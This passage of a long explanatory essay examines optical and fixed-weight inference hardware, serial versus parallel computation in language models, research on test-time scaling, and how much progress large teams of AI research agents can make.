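| 10¹⁵ | 1 cm × 1 cm × 10 m | 1 millijoule | 1 kilojoule | 1 microsecond | 25 milliseconds |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 cm × 10 cm × 100 m | 10 millijoules | 1 megajoule | 10 microseconds | 25 milliseconds |

The energy rises so slowly because computing with light inside the glass takes almost none, while the laser pulse and the conversion to and from electronic signals use nearly all of it. The energy they use depends on the width of the tube and the number of inputs and outputs, which grow only as the cube root of the number of weights. The team limits the average optical power to 1 kilowatt, so the energy per pass determines the time per pass. Light would cross a metre of glass in 5 nanoseconds.

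These are only rough estimates. An appendix describes a tube for 10¹⁸ weights with an eighth of the volume given in the table, and Wright and colleagues warn that their figures for the surrounding electronics may be wrong by more than a factor of ten. They assume that GPUs use every weight for every token, which overstates the energy needed to run recent mixture-of-experts models. They also assume that about five million GPUs could work on one pass without any communication delay, which favors the GPUs far too much. But at a trillion weights the estimated gap in energy is 10,000-fold, so the glass could use much more energy than estimated and still use less than the GPUs. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt grows 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, computers built on ordinary chips would need more than 30 years to improve 10,000-fold.

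It's less clear that a cubic micrometre of glass can serve as a weight. The trillion-weight tube has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. When the light is weak, a table of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, or 100 million, fully describes what the tube does to an input. The other 99.99 per cent of the supposed weights could contribute only through nonlinear effects. The team treats it as an open question which calculations such a medium can express.

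No one knows whether AI needs models of this size, either. Wright and his co-authors point out that developers have tended to use whatever scale hardware allowed, and that the human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each probably doing more than one artificial weight. But they also show that the comparison is loose, since counting the brain's proteins instead of its synapses would give about 10²⁴. A stronger argument for building such models into hardware is that ordinary computers would struggle to run them. At one byte per weight, 10¹⁸ weights take up an exabyte, and reading them once over a link that carries a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days.

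### Training, noise and manufacture

The glass tube would make a finished model cheaper to run, but somebody would first have to train the model on ordinary computers. Under the Chinchilla rule, a conventional model with 10¹⁵ weights needs 2 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, so training it takes 1.2 × 10³² FLOP by the 6·N·D formula. That is about 150,000 times the estimate for today's largest runs and slightly above Epoch AI's range for the latency wall. Training the glass would take still more, because the computer would have to simulate how light moves through it, and simulating most physical systems takes far more than a few operations per weight.

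Wright and colleagues suggest several ways around this. A neural network could learn to approximate the simulation, or existing optical models could help to design larger ones. Developers could also join thousands of smaller optical models and train only a digital "manager" that selects which of them to use. The last idea seems the most practical, since each part could stay near a trillion weights, but the joined models wouldn't necessarily be as capable as a single model with the same total number of weights.

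Noise is a second problem. Errors in an analogue device carry through to the result, whereas digital circuits correct small disturbances at every step because they only have to tell a 0 from a 1. The tube's energy estimate relies on many noisy contributions averaging out by the time the light reaches the detectors. Zhang and colleagues rejected analogue circuits for *BitROM* because language models are very sensitive to arithmetic errors. Light also fades as it travels, so a long tube would need amplifiers, whose energy use the estimates mostly leave out.

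Manufacturing may be the hardest part. To write a trillion features into glass in a month, a machine would have to make almost 400,000 a second, each about a micrometre across and in the right place in three dimensions. For 10¹⁸ features, it would need to be a million times as fast. One bad defect could scatter enough light to ruin the device. The largest programmable analogue chips, a related technology, hold fewer than 100 million weights. Fixed weights should be easier to scale up, since a 300-millimetre wafer with a fixed optical pattern could hold over a trillion spots, while the best programmable light modulators have about ten million pixels.

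The team also looked at electronic versions, which existing chip factories could make. The simplest is a grid of wires with a fixed resistor at each crossing. The team left this design's energy per pass out of its table because the figure depended so heavily on the assumptions. Its best estimate was that losses in the wires grow as the fourth power of the number of rows, so doubling the rows would multiply those losses by 16.

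No two copies of an analogue device would be exactly alike, so a model that worked in simulation might behave differently in each finished tube. A small digital network before or after the glass could correct for the differences, or designers could leave a few of the weights adjustable. If every copy needed its own correction, the maker would have to train and test each one separately. As with Taalas's chip, the owner couldn't easily correct a fault in the weights, but an attacker would also find it harder to tamper with them. The glass would also change with heat and age, so a device that passed its tests when new would need retesting later.

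## Problems that need serial steps and problems that can be split

Cerebras's wafers and Taalas's chip speed up a single answer, while a large GPU cluster is better at producing many answers at once. Which is more useful depends on whether the problem can be split. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that many important problems can't be. It claims that progress in reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing.

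Sudoku illustrates the difference. In an easy puzzle, many squares don't depend on one another, so several people could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, most squares can't be filled in until others have been. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people only speed up the easy ones.

### NC, P and the circuit value problem

In Amdahl's law, the serial share of a job is fixed. Complexity theorists, who study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, ask whether a better method could reduce that share. Let n be the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve much faster. The number of processors may grow as a power of n, but the number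 of sequential steps may grow only as a power of log n. For a million items, log n (base 2) is about 20 and its square about 400. Liu and his co-authors refer to NC as TC.

Adding a million numbers is in NC. Half a million processors can add them in pairs, half as many can add the results in pairs, and after 20 rounds one number is left. Some problems that look serial can be split the same way. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks where each cup ended up. Following the cups one shuffle at a time takes a thousand steps. But any two shuffles in a row can be replaced by a single shuffle with the same effect, so processors can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs and finish in ten rounds.

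The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems not to split. The task is to find the output bit of a circuit of logic gates, given the circuit's diagram and its input bits. Gates at the same depth can run at the same time, but deeper gates need the outputs of earlier ones. If the circuit is wide and a million layers deep, nobody knows how to get the answer in far fewer than a million steps without an impossibly large number of processors.

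The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be converted into it, and the conversion is itself easy to run in parallel. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore work for every problem in P, and NC and P would be the same class. Nobody has proved that NC differs from P, but most computer scientists believe it does, and Liu and his co-authors state it as an assumption.

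Another example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each tick, a table with eight entries determines every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value after many ticks is P-complete. A simulation of a million cells for a million ticks can use a million processors at once, but as far as anyone knows it still needs close to a million sequential steps. Exact simulation of colliding particles has the same difficulty, because colliding billiard balls can imitate any logic circuit.

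The case that mathematical reasoning needs serial steps is weaker. A school word problem has the structure of a small circuit, since some quantities depend on others. But complexity theory describes what happens as problems grow, and a word problem with six calculations in a row is small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the worst cases, and that a parallel method may handle most real cases or give a good enough approximation. Even if NC differs from P, a parallel method for a P-complete problem might cut the number of steps to its square root, say from a million to a thousand, and save nearly all of the running time. For problems that probably lie outside P, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, the total amount of work is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of steps that must be done in order.

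### How much serial work a language model does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A model with 96 layers goes through 96 sequential steps on each forward pass, whether its input has ten tokens or 30,000. As a result, a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that one forward pass can, a theorem from 2023 that *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates. The problems that such circuits can solve belong to a class called TC⁰, which is probably much smaller than NC.

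The five-cup problem is probably outside TC⁰, because the number of rounds it needs grows with the number of shuffles. A model could instead memorise the result of every possible sequence, but each shuffle can rearrange five cups in 120 ways, so a table for ten shuffles would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. A 96-layer model can still handle short sequences. The theory implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length, unless the model also becomes impossibly large.

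Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, can remove this limit because each token the model writes adds another pass through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contributed to the proof that a transformer can solve every problem in P if the length of its reasoning can grow as a power of n. But a model whose reasoning grows only as log n stays within TC⁰, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). The proof about P shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

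Diffusion models start from noise and refine it over many passes, one after another. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass has fixed depth, even an unlimited number of passes leaves the model within TC⁰. This is because a well-trained diffusion model gets close to its final result after a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of fixed-depth passes still has fixed depth. They cite experiments consistent with this, in which image generation stopped improving at about 300 passes and a text model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

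However, the theorem assumes that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the problem, so it doesn't cover models that write down intermediate results. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) studies models that start with fully masked text and fill in several positions per pass. With enough passes and enough room for text, such a model can imitate chain of thought. If the number of passes grows as a power of log n, it can solve exactly the problems in NC. It could track the cups in about log n passes, while an ordinary model would need a number of tokens proportional to the number of shuffles. If NC differs from P, filling in several positions at once would bring no such gain for P-complete problems.

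So the claim that diffusion models can't solve serial problems is too broad for models that write text. But Svete and Sabharwal assume that the model chooses perfectly which positions to fill next, and they leave open whether training could produce such a model.

### When repeated attempts help

Extra computing can also go into separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

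chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If each independent attempt has a small probability p of success, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to get an even chance of at least one success. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems in a set, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computing.

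A long chain of decisions can make p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, tiny. If a proof depends on 20 choices and a hurried attempt gets each one right half the time, p is about one in a million, and it takes roughly 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of finding the proof. A model that could notice each mistake and redo that choice would make about 40 choices on average, all within one attempt.

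The formula also requires a way to recognise the right answer. When the answer is a program, tests can often do this. Without a check, a common method is majority voting, in which the most frequent answer wins. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts give the right answer and 40 per cent give the same wrong one. Ten attempts with a reliable check then succeed 97 per cent of the time, whereas with voting, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

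### One long chain against many short ones

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task on which long chains of thought have a very large advantage. The model gets a jumbled list of links between points and has to work out which of two targets connects to the starting point. Each junction has a short route, a long route and a dead end, and the model has to follow them to tell them apart.

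The team trained small four-layer transformers on this task, some on examples of the shortest path and others on complete searches that included wrong turns. On the largest networks, which had five stages, the models trained on searches found a valid path every time and those trained on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path models did about as well as a random walk, which has a 1/(3 × 4^(d − 1)) chance of taking the shortest path through d stages, or one in 768 for five. Repeated attempts improved these models' results in line with this formula, so the number of attempts they would need grows exponentially with the number of stages.

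Three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance on a similar task. Extra attempts started to help only after that point.

Results on ordinary benchmarks conflict, but two studies favor sequential reasoning. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote three, six or nine answers, either independently or with each answer building on the previous ones. At equal token budgets, the sequential method scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. *L1* (2025) trained models to reason to a set length and also found that longer chains almost always beat voting among separate answers at the same budget.

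*Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports the opposite, with parallel attempts ahead on every benchmark it used. The table shows scores at equal budgets.

| Study | Model | Test | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra, 6 answers | Qwen3-235B | AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| same | Qwen3-235B | GPQA Diamond | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| same | gpt-oss-120B | GPQA Diamond | 72.7% | 71.2% |
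| *Scaling over Scaling*, 32 attempts | 1.5 billion weights | AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 53.3% |

The largest gap in the table is probably due to Sharma and Chopra's limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which is short for a hard competition problem. Many independent attempts may have hit the limit before reaching an answer, while the sequential ones could continue in the next step. The experiment is good evidence that a chain has to be long enough to finish, but weaker evidence about how to use additional tokens once it is.

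Most studies that favour parallel attempts compare them with making a model continue or revise an answer it had already finished. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), ten fresh solutions included a correct answer more often than 40 rounds of revision did, for the same number of tokens. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), parallel attempts were about 22 and 47 per cent more accurate than two ways of making a model think for longer, with 16,000 tokens in each case. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the difference to models trying fewer new approaches when they see their earlier answers. Forced continuation can still help, as in *s1* (2025), where it raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent.

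Long answers are also often wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to each question and found that the longest were, on average, 5.4 to 18.8 percentage points less accurate than answers picked at random. But a model may write more when it is failing to solve a problem, so cutting its reasoning short wouldn't necessarily help.

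### Finding an idea and carrying it out

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) gives the most useful account of when length matters. The paper distinguishes finding a strategy from turning it into a complete proof. It tested four recent models on 57 Olympiad problems. A model had eight blocks of 200,000 tokens, which it could use for one long attempt or several shorter ones.

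Suppose a model has eight blocks in which to find a proof, and each block gives it a 5 per cent chance of finding a working strategy. If it can always finish the proof in the block where it finds the strategy, it succeeds 34 per cent of the time, whether the eight blocks form one attempt or eight. If finishing the proof always takes one more block, eight one-block attempts never succeed, four two-block attempts succeed 19 per cent of the time, and one eight-block attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

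To measure the second stage, the researchers gave the models a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed 162 of 171 trials within one block and 168 within eight, so it hardly needed extra length once it had the idea. The repeated-attempt formula predicted its unaided results well. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed several blocks to complete a proof. Accounting for this reduced the typical error in predicting its results on one long attempt from 7.2 to 2.9 solved trials out of 171.

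For a model like GPT-5.5, a fast chip and a group of ordinary ones are almost interchangeable for writing these proofs. At 100 tokens a second, eight parallel attempts of one block each take 33 minutes. One attempt of eight blocks takes 4.4 hours at that speed, but 36 minutes at the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI promises for Sol on Cerebras chips. But the parallel attempts need a reliable way to pick out the correct proof. In the experiment, another model graded the proofs, and a panel of former Olympiad medallists agreed with it on 48 of the 50 they checked.

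A model's earlier reasoning on a problem mostly saves tokens. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a small model did better when it continued its own unfinished reasoning than when it restarted with the same total budget, in all nine cases where the two could be compared. But in 11 of 13 cases, a restart with enough tokens reached the same success threshold, so the earlier reasoning rarely contained anything the model couldn't find again.

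Restarting may be more wasteful in tasks that involve tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Dividing a fixed budget among parallel attempts worked best on medical and general-knowledge questions, and worst on tasks where the model had to keep working in one environment, such as a code repository. This may be because each new attempt has to explore the environment again.

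### Splitting a single answer

Some answers contain parts that don't depend on each other. *Learning to Keep a Promise* (2025) presents PASTA, a system that trains a model to mark such parts as it writes. For each marked part, the software starts a separate thread to write the passage while the main thread continues. When the model needs the results, it writes another mark and waits. The software then inserts the finished passages, and the model continues with all of them in its context. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) gives the example of a question about the length of a line. One thread extracts the coordinates, another writes out the length formula, and the main thread combines them.

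On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, PASTA was between 1.21 and 1.93 times as fast as ordinary generation, depending on the version. In comparisons with ordinary answers, the slowest version's answers won 2.2 per cent more often, and the fastest version's won 7.1 per cent less often. The fastest version still took more than half the original time, which means much of the writing was still serial. The threads can share one GPU, as the requests in a batch do.

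Jin's thesis also describes Planned Diffusion, in which a model writes a short plan one token at a time and then uses diffusion to fill in the planned sections in parallel. This takes far fewer sequential passes through the model than ordinary generation.

Looking things up often splits more easily than writing. *CHART* (2026) compared two versions of a search agent, each allowed about 25 searches per question. The version that sent about four searches at once needed less than a quarter as many turns as the other. It also answered six more of the 150 test questions correctly, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

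### Which tasks gain from faster chips

| Task | Effect of more chips | Effect of faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a million documents | Almost proportional gain | Similar gain, usually at a higher price |
| Writing a program that tests can check, with a few per cent chance per attempt | Large gain from repeated attempts | Each attempt ends sooner |
| Answering a question with no reliable check | Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common | Allows more reasoning in the same time |
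| Finishing a long proof once the idea is clear | Little gain | Almost proportional gain |
| Simulating a physical system | More detail in each time step | More time steps per hour |

A faster chip helps with every task in the table, so the choice often depends on price. Fast tokens can cost many times as much as slow ones, as they do on the GB200, so running many slow copies is much cheaper for work that can be split. Extra copies don't help with a long chain of dependent steps, but a slow system can produce the same reasoning as a fast one if it has more time. A faster chip therefore makes a serial problem solvable only if the slower chip would miss a deadline, and otherwise it produces the same answer sooner.

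## Many AI researchers working in parallel

Some research tasks can be done in parallel, but others have to be done in order, so a million AI researchers won't make discoveries a million times as fast as one. How much a company gains from running more copies of an AI researcher matters for forecasts of AI progress, because many forecasters expect AI models to take over AI research.

In 2023, Steinhardt forecast that a language model in 2030 would think about five times as fast as a human, and that its developer would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of human-speed work. He thought there was an even chance that the true speed would be between 0.5 and 20 times that of a human, and an even chance that the amount of work would be between 400,000 and 10 million years.

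### Where the 1.8 million years come from

A company that can train a model also has the chips to run many copies of it. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training compute could have generated about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that rate, one person would have to think nonstop for about 3,400 years to produce as many tokens.

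For 2030 he assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows as the square root of training compute, and so does the cost of each token. The number of tokens that the training compute could produce therefore also grows as the square root, here about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget, which made it needlessly expensive to run. Together these give

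3,400 × 180 × 4 = about 2.5 million years

Steinhardt then lowered the factor of 180 to about 100, mainly because good training text might run out. That gives 1.4 million years, a little less than the 1.8 million he settled on.

He wrote that the copies could finish this work in 2.4 months, since each would run at five times human speed, but that would take more chips than the developer would have under his other figures. For a training run of 1.2 years, he calculated that the developer's chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, which equals the output of 300,000 copies at five times that speed. Those chips would need 1.2 years to do 1.8 million years of work. To finish in 2.4 months, the developer would need six times as many chips.

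Steinhardt also expected the copies to learn together. If a million copies each gathered a day's experience and the developer trained the shared weights on all of it, every copy would gain about 2,500 years of experience per day. Batch size isn't an obstacle, since a million copies at 500 tokens a minute would take two seconds to fill a batch of 17 million tokens, a size Merrill and colleagues found was still efficient. It's less clear how much a model would learn from each day's experience, because much of it would be repetitive and many conversations don't show whether the model's answer was right.

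By 2026 the speed forecast had already come true. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is about six times Steinhardt's figure for human thought, and Cerebras's claimed 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6 is nearly 120 times it. However, these multiples depend on how we measure thinking. Steinhardt's 380 words a minute counts the clipped phrases people think in. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute, which is faster than Opus 5 writes.

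Training compute is also ahead of Steinhardt's forecast. If the largest runs now use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keep growing fourfold a year, they will pass 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. He guessed that the 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, or two working days, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

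### Speed and copies in research

A simple rule shows why a work-year from many slow copies may be worth less than a work-year from one fast copy:

progress = s·N^a

Here s is the speed of each worker, N is the number of workers, and a measures how much of the parallel effort is useful, from 0 (extra workers add nothing) to 1 (nothing is wasted). If a is 0.5, having 100 times as many workers gives 10 times the progress, while making each worker 100 times faster gives 100 times the progress.

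A hundred copies of an AI researcher make less progress than a single copy running a hundred times as fast, because some of them try the same idea and none can use a result that another hasn't found yet. The single copy does the same amount of work in sequence, so it can use every result in the next step.

Under Steinhardt's cost-speed rule, an operator can replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. This speeds up research if a is below two-thirds, because 125^(2/3) is 25. On real hardware, reaching high speeds means giving up more copies than the rule predicts. The next table, based on SemiAnalysis's measurements of DeepSeek R1 on the GB200, starts with enough GPUs to run 1,000 AI workers at 25 tokens a second and sets their progress at 1.

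| Speed of each worker (tokens per second) | Workers on the same GPUs | Progress if a = 0.3 | Progress if a = 0.5 | Progress if a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 120 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With a = 0.5, the company should run 120 workers at a moderate speed. Four very fast workers would make only half as much progress as the original thousand.

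The rule also holds only if researchers who think faster finish sooner, but they may spend much of their time waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, if waiting takes up 10 per cent of the time and the experiments don't get faster, thinking a hundred times as fast makes the research only 9.2 times as fast. If waiting takes up half the time, the research goes only about twice as fast. A hundred workers at ordinary speed can each wait for a different experiment at the same time. If a is 0.5, they make more progress than one worker at a hundred times the speed when waiting takes up more than about 9 per cent of the time. This requires enough chips to run all their experiments at once.

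*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on whether a crash programme could build human-level AI, makes the same point about money. Extra funding helps when researchers can try several approaches at once and get results quickly. It helps much less when each sub-problem depends on the one before, or when each test takes a long time. In September 2026 OpenAI named computing power as one limit on its research and expected it to matter more as other bottlenecks eased.

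Forecasters have mostly assumed a value for the exponent a. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI development used 0.7, which means that 100 times as many workers produce 25 times as much progress. A reviewer lowered it to 0.1, which cuts the gain to a factor of 1.6, and found that this added years to the model's timeline.

### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

If a is fixed at any value above zero, enough workers can produce any rate of progress. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

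With better tools, the factory could use more engineers. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools and methods that help people or machines divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Another example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. At any given time, the existing parallelization technology limits how many researchers can do useful work, and hiring more adds nothing until the technology improves.

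Once AI can do all AI research, it could set off an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that this feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

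In a simplified version of the model, let A be the quality of the algorithms and R the number of AI researchers. Then

growth rate of A ∝ R^a / A^b

where b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). If a is larger than b, progress keeps accelerating.

Suppose the number of researchers who can work usefully at once is proportional to A^c. If c is below 1, the number of researchers eventually exceeds this limit, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a·c − b). The next table shows Trammell's three cases with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration.

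| c | Increase in the limit when algorithms improve tenfold | Change in the growth rate | Trammell's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | at least 10-fold | doubles | The standard explosion |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | rises by 41% | A slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | none | Steady exponential growth |

Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, historical data contain information about a and b but very little about c.

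He gives two reasons why AI research can't be split into parallel work without limit. The first is that some steps in experiments, including training runs, have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. A company also can't avoid these sequential steps by testing every possible combination of weights, because a model with ten trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) combinations, far too many to store, let alone test.

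The second reason is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and move to the most promising problems. AI workers may do this much better than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. The number of AI researchers could then grow until it reached the new limit.

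Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard result in statistics gives an idea of the cost. If the errors in N estimates have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth only ten independent judges. Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can train copies to think differently, perhaps more differently than people do.

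### Better researchers instead of more of them

Even when adding more AI researchers wouldn't help, a company can make each one better at judging which experiments are worth running, and so get more progress out of the same experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this judgement in AI models and compared them with human experts. The paper's results were then put into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which had assumed that judgement improves more slowly. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone caused accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The 88 per cent figure relies on extending a recent trend, and on assumptions about parts of research judgement that the test didn't measure.

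Trammell accepts that better judgement is a separate route to faster progress, so this narrows his argument without refuting it. Good judgement reduces the number of experiments a company needs, but doesn't shorten any of them. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater capability alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion. Capability raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but a company also needs more efficient algorithms to run enough AI researchers to approach that limit.

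Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, offer a different reply. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors made growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if further tasks were automated fast enough. But their bottlenecks are tasks that AI can't yet do, whereas Trammell's limit would remain even if AI could do every task.

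The limit may also be so high that it makes little difference for years. Trammell doesn't claim to know where the limit is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

### Experiments with different numbers of agents

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment close to the one Trammell proposes, though with only four agents. On one of its four tasks, improving the training of a small language model, four agents working separately did no better than one. On a programming-contest problem they raised the average best score by 21 per cent, but the score rose by only 1.2 per cent in the second half of the budget. Letting the agents communicate helped on some tasks but didn't stop progress from levelling off. Periodically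 clearing their accumulated context did help, which suggests that agents get stuck on their earlier ideas.

*Agensh* (2026) tested the widest range of team sizes, with up to 1,024 agents. The agents had to recreate complex existing programs, and the researchers measured the share of each program's tests that the new version passed. For pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent reached 33.9 per cent in six hours, 128 agents reached 50.9 per cent and 1,024 reached 55.1 per cent. The last eightfold increase in agents added only 4.2 percentage points, although the remaining tests may also have been harder.

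*Agensh* also recorded how long teams took to pass 30 per cent of pandoc's tests, which gives a rough estimate of the exponent *a*. The team of eight agents had done so by the 90-minute check, the team of 32 by the 60-minute check and the team of 128 by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore took a third of the time, and since 16^0.4 is about 3, *a* is around 0.4. If the checks were half an hour apart, the true value could be as low as 0.25, or well above 0.4. Recreating a program is probably also easier to divide among agents than research is, because the finished program already exists and its tests show what is missing.

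A constant a may be the wrong description anyway. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to the performance of AI research agents on a scale of 0 to 100:

performance = 100·g / (g + 1), with g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

where N is the number of agents, t is the running time, and α, β and γ are constants. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large team adds about the same amount to g, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. When βN is 10, g grows as if a were 0.38, and when βN is 100, as if it were 0.21. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, and gave time and team size the same form. The fit therefore can't establish that returns diminish or that time is worth more than agents.

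In these experiments, larger teams generally used more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) instead compared teams with a single agent on equal budgets. On a web-research test, agents that worked independently did 35 per cent worse than the single agent, while teams with more structured coordination did slightly better. On command-line tasks, independent agents did 2 per cent better than the single agent, and a team with a central coordinator did 19 per cent worse. No single way of organising a team worked best on both.

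Good organisation can still raise the return on extra agents. In tests of *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to make GPU programs run faster. Agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time than those from agents working independently. Organising agents this way is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, although the gains are modest.

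Agents can also coordinate worse in larger groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 to 20 agents generally raised total output but lowered efficiency per agent, from 95 to 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) tested groups of one, three, five and seven agents that looked for gaps in existing research, and the group of three got the best average rating. The test used only ten tasks, so the small differences between three, five and seven agents could be due to chance.

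The largest group of AI agents to work on a single research problem had about ten thousand agents. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a group of that size produced OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups. OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents contributed. *Avalon-M1* also cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, in which larger teams, of up to a hundred agents, scored higher than smaller ones, with diminishing returns.

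### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August (The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). If each agent wrote continuously at the speed of Opus 5, together they would produce text as fast as about 190,000 people think, using Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed. The real number must be lower, because agents also wait for programs to run.

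Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model didn't cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

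These statements aren't enough to calculate the value of a. If 30,000 agents made research less than twice as fast as one would, a would have to be below 0.07, but this assumes that the agents are 30,000 researchers on one problem. They actually work alongside human staff on many separate tasks. The number of agents is also from August, while the finding about acceleration concerns a model released in July. Anthropic hasn't reported how its progress changes when it runs half as many agents. The statements do show that a company can run tens of thousands of agents while people still direct and review the work.

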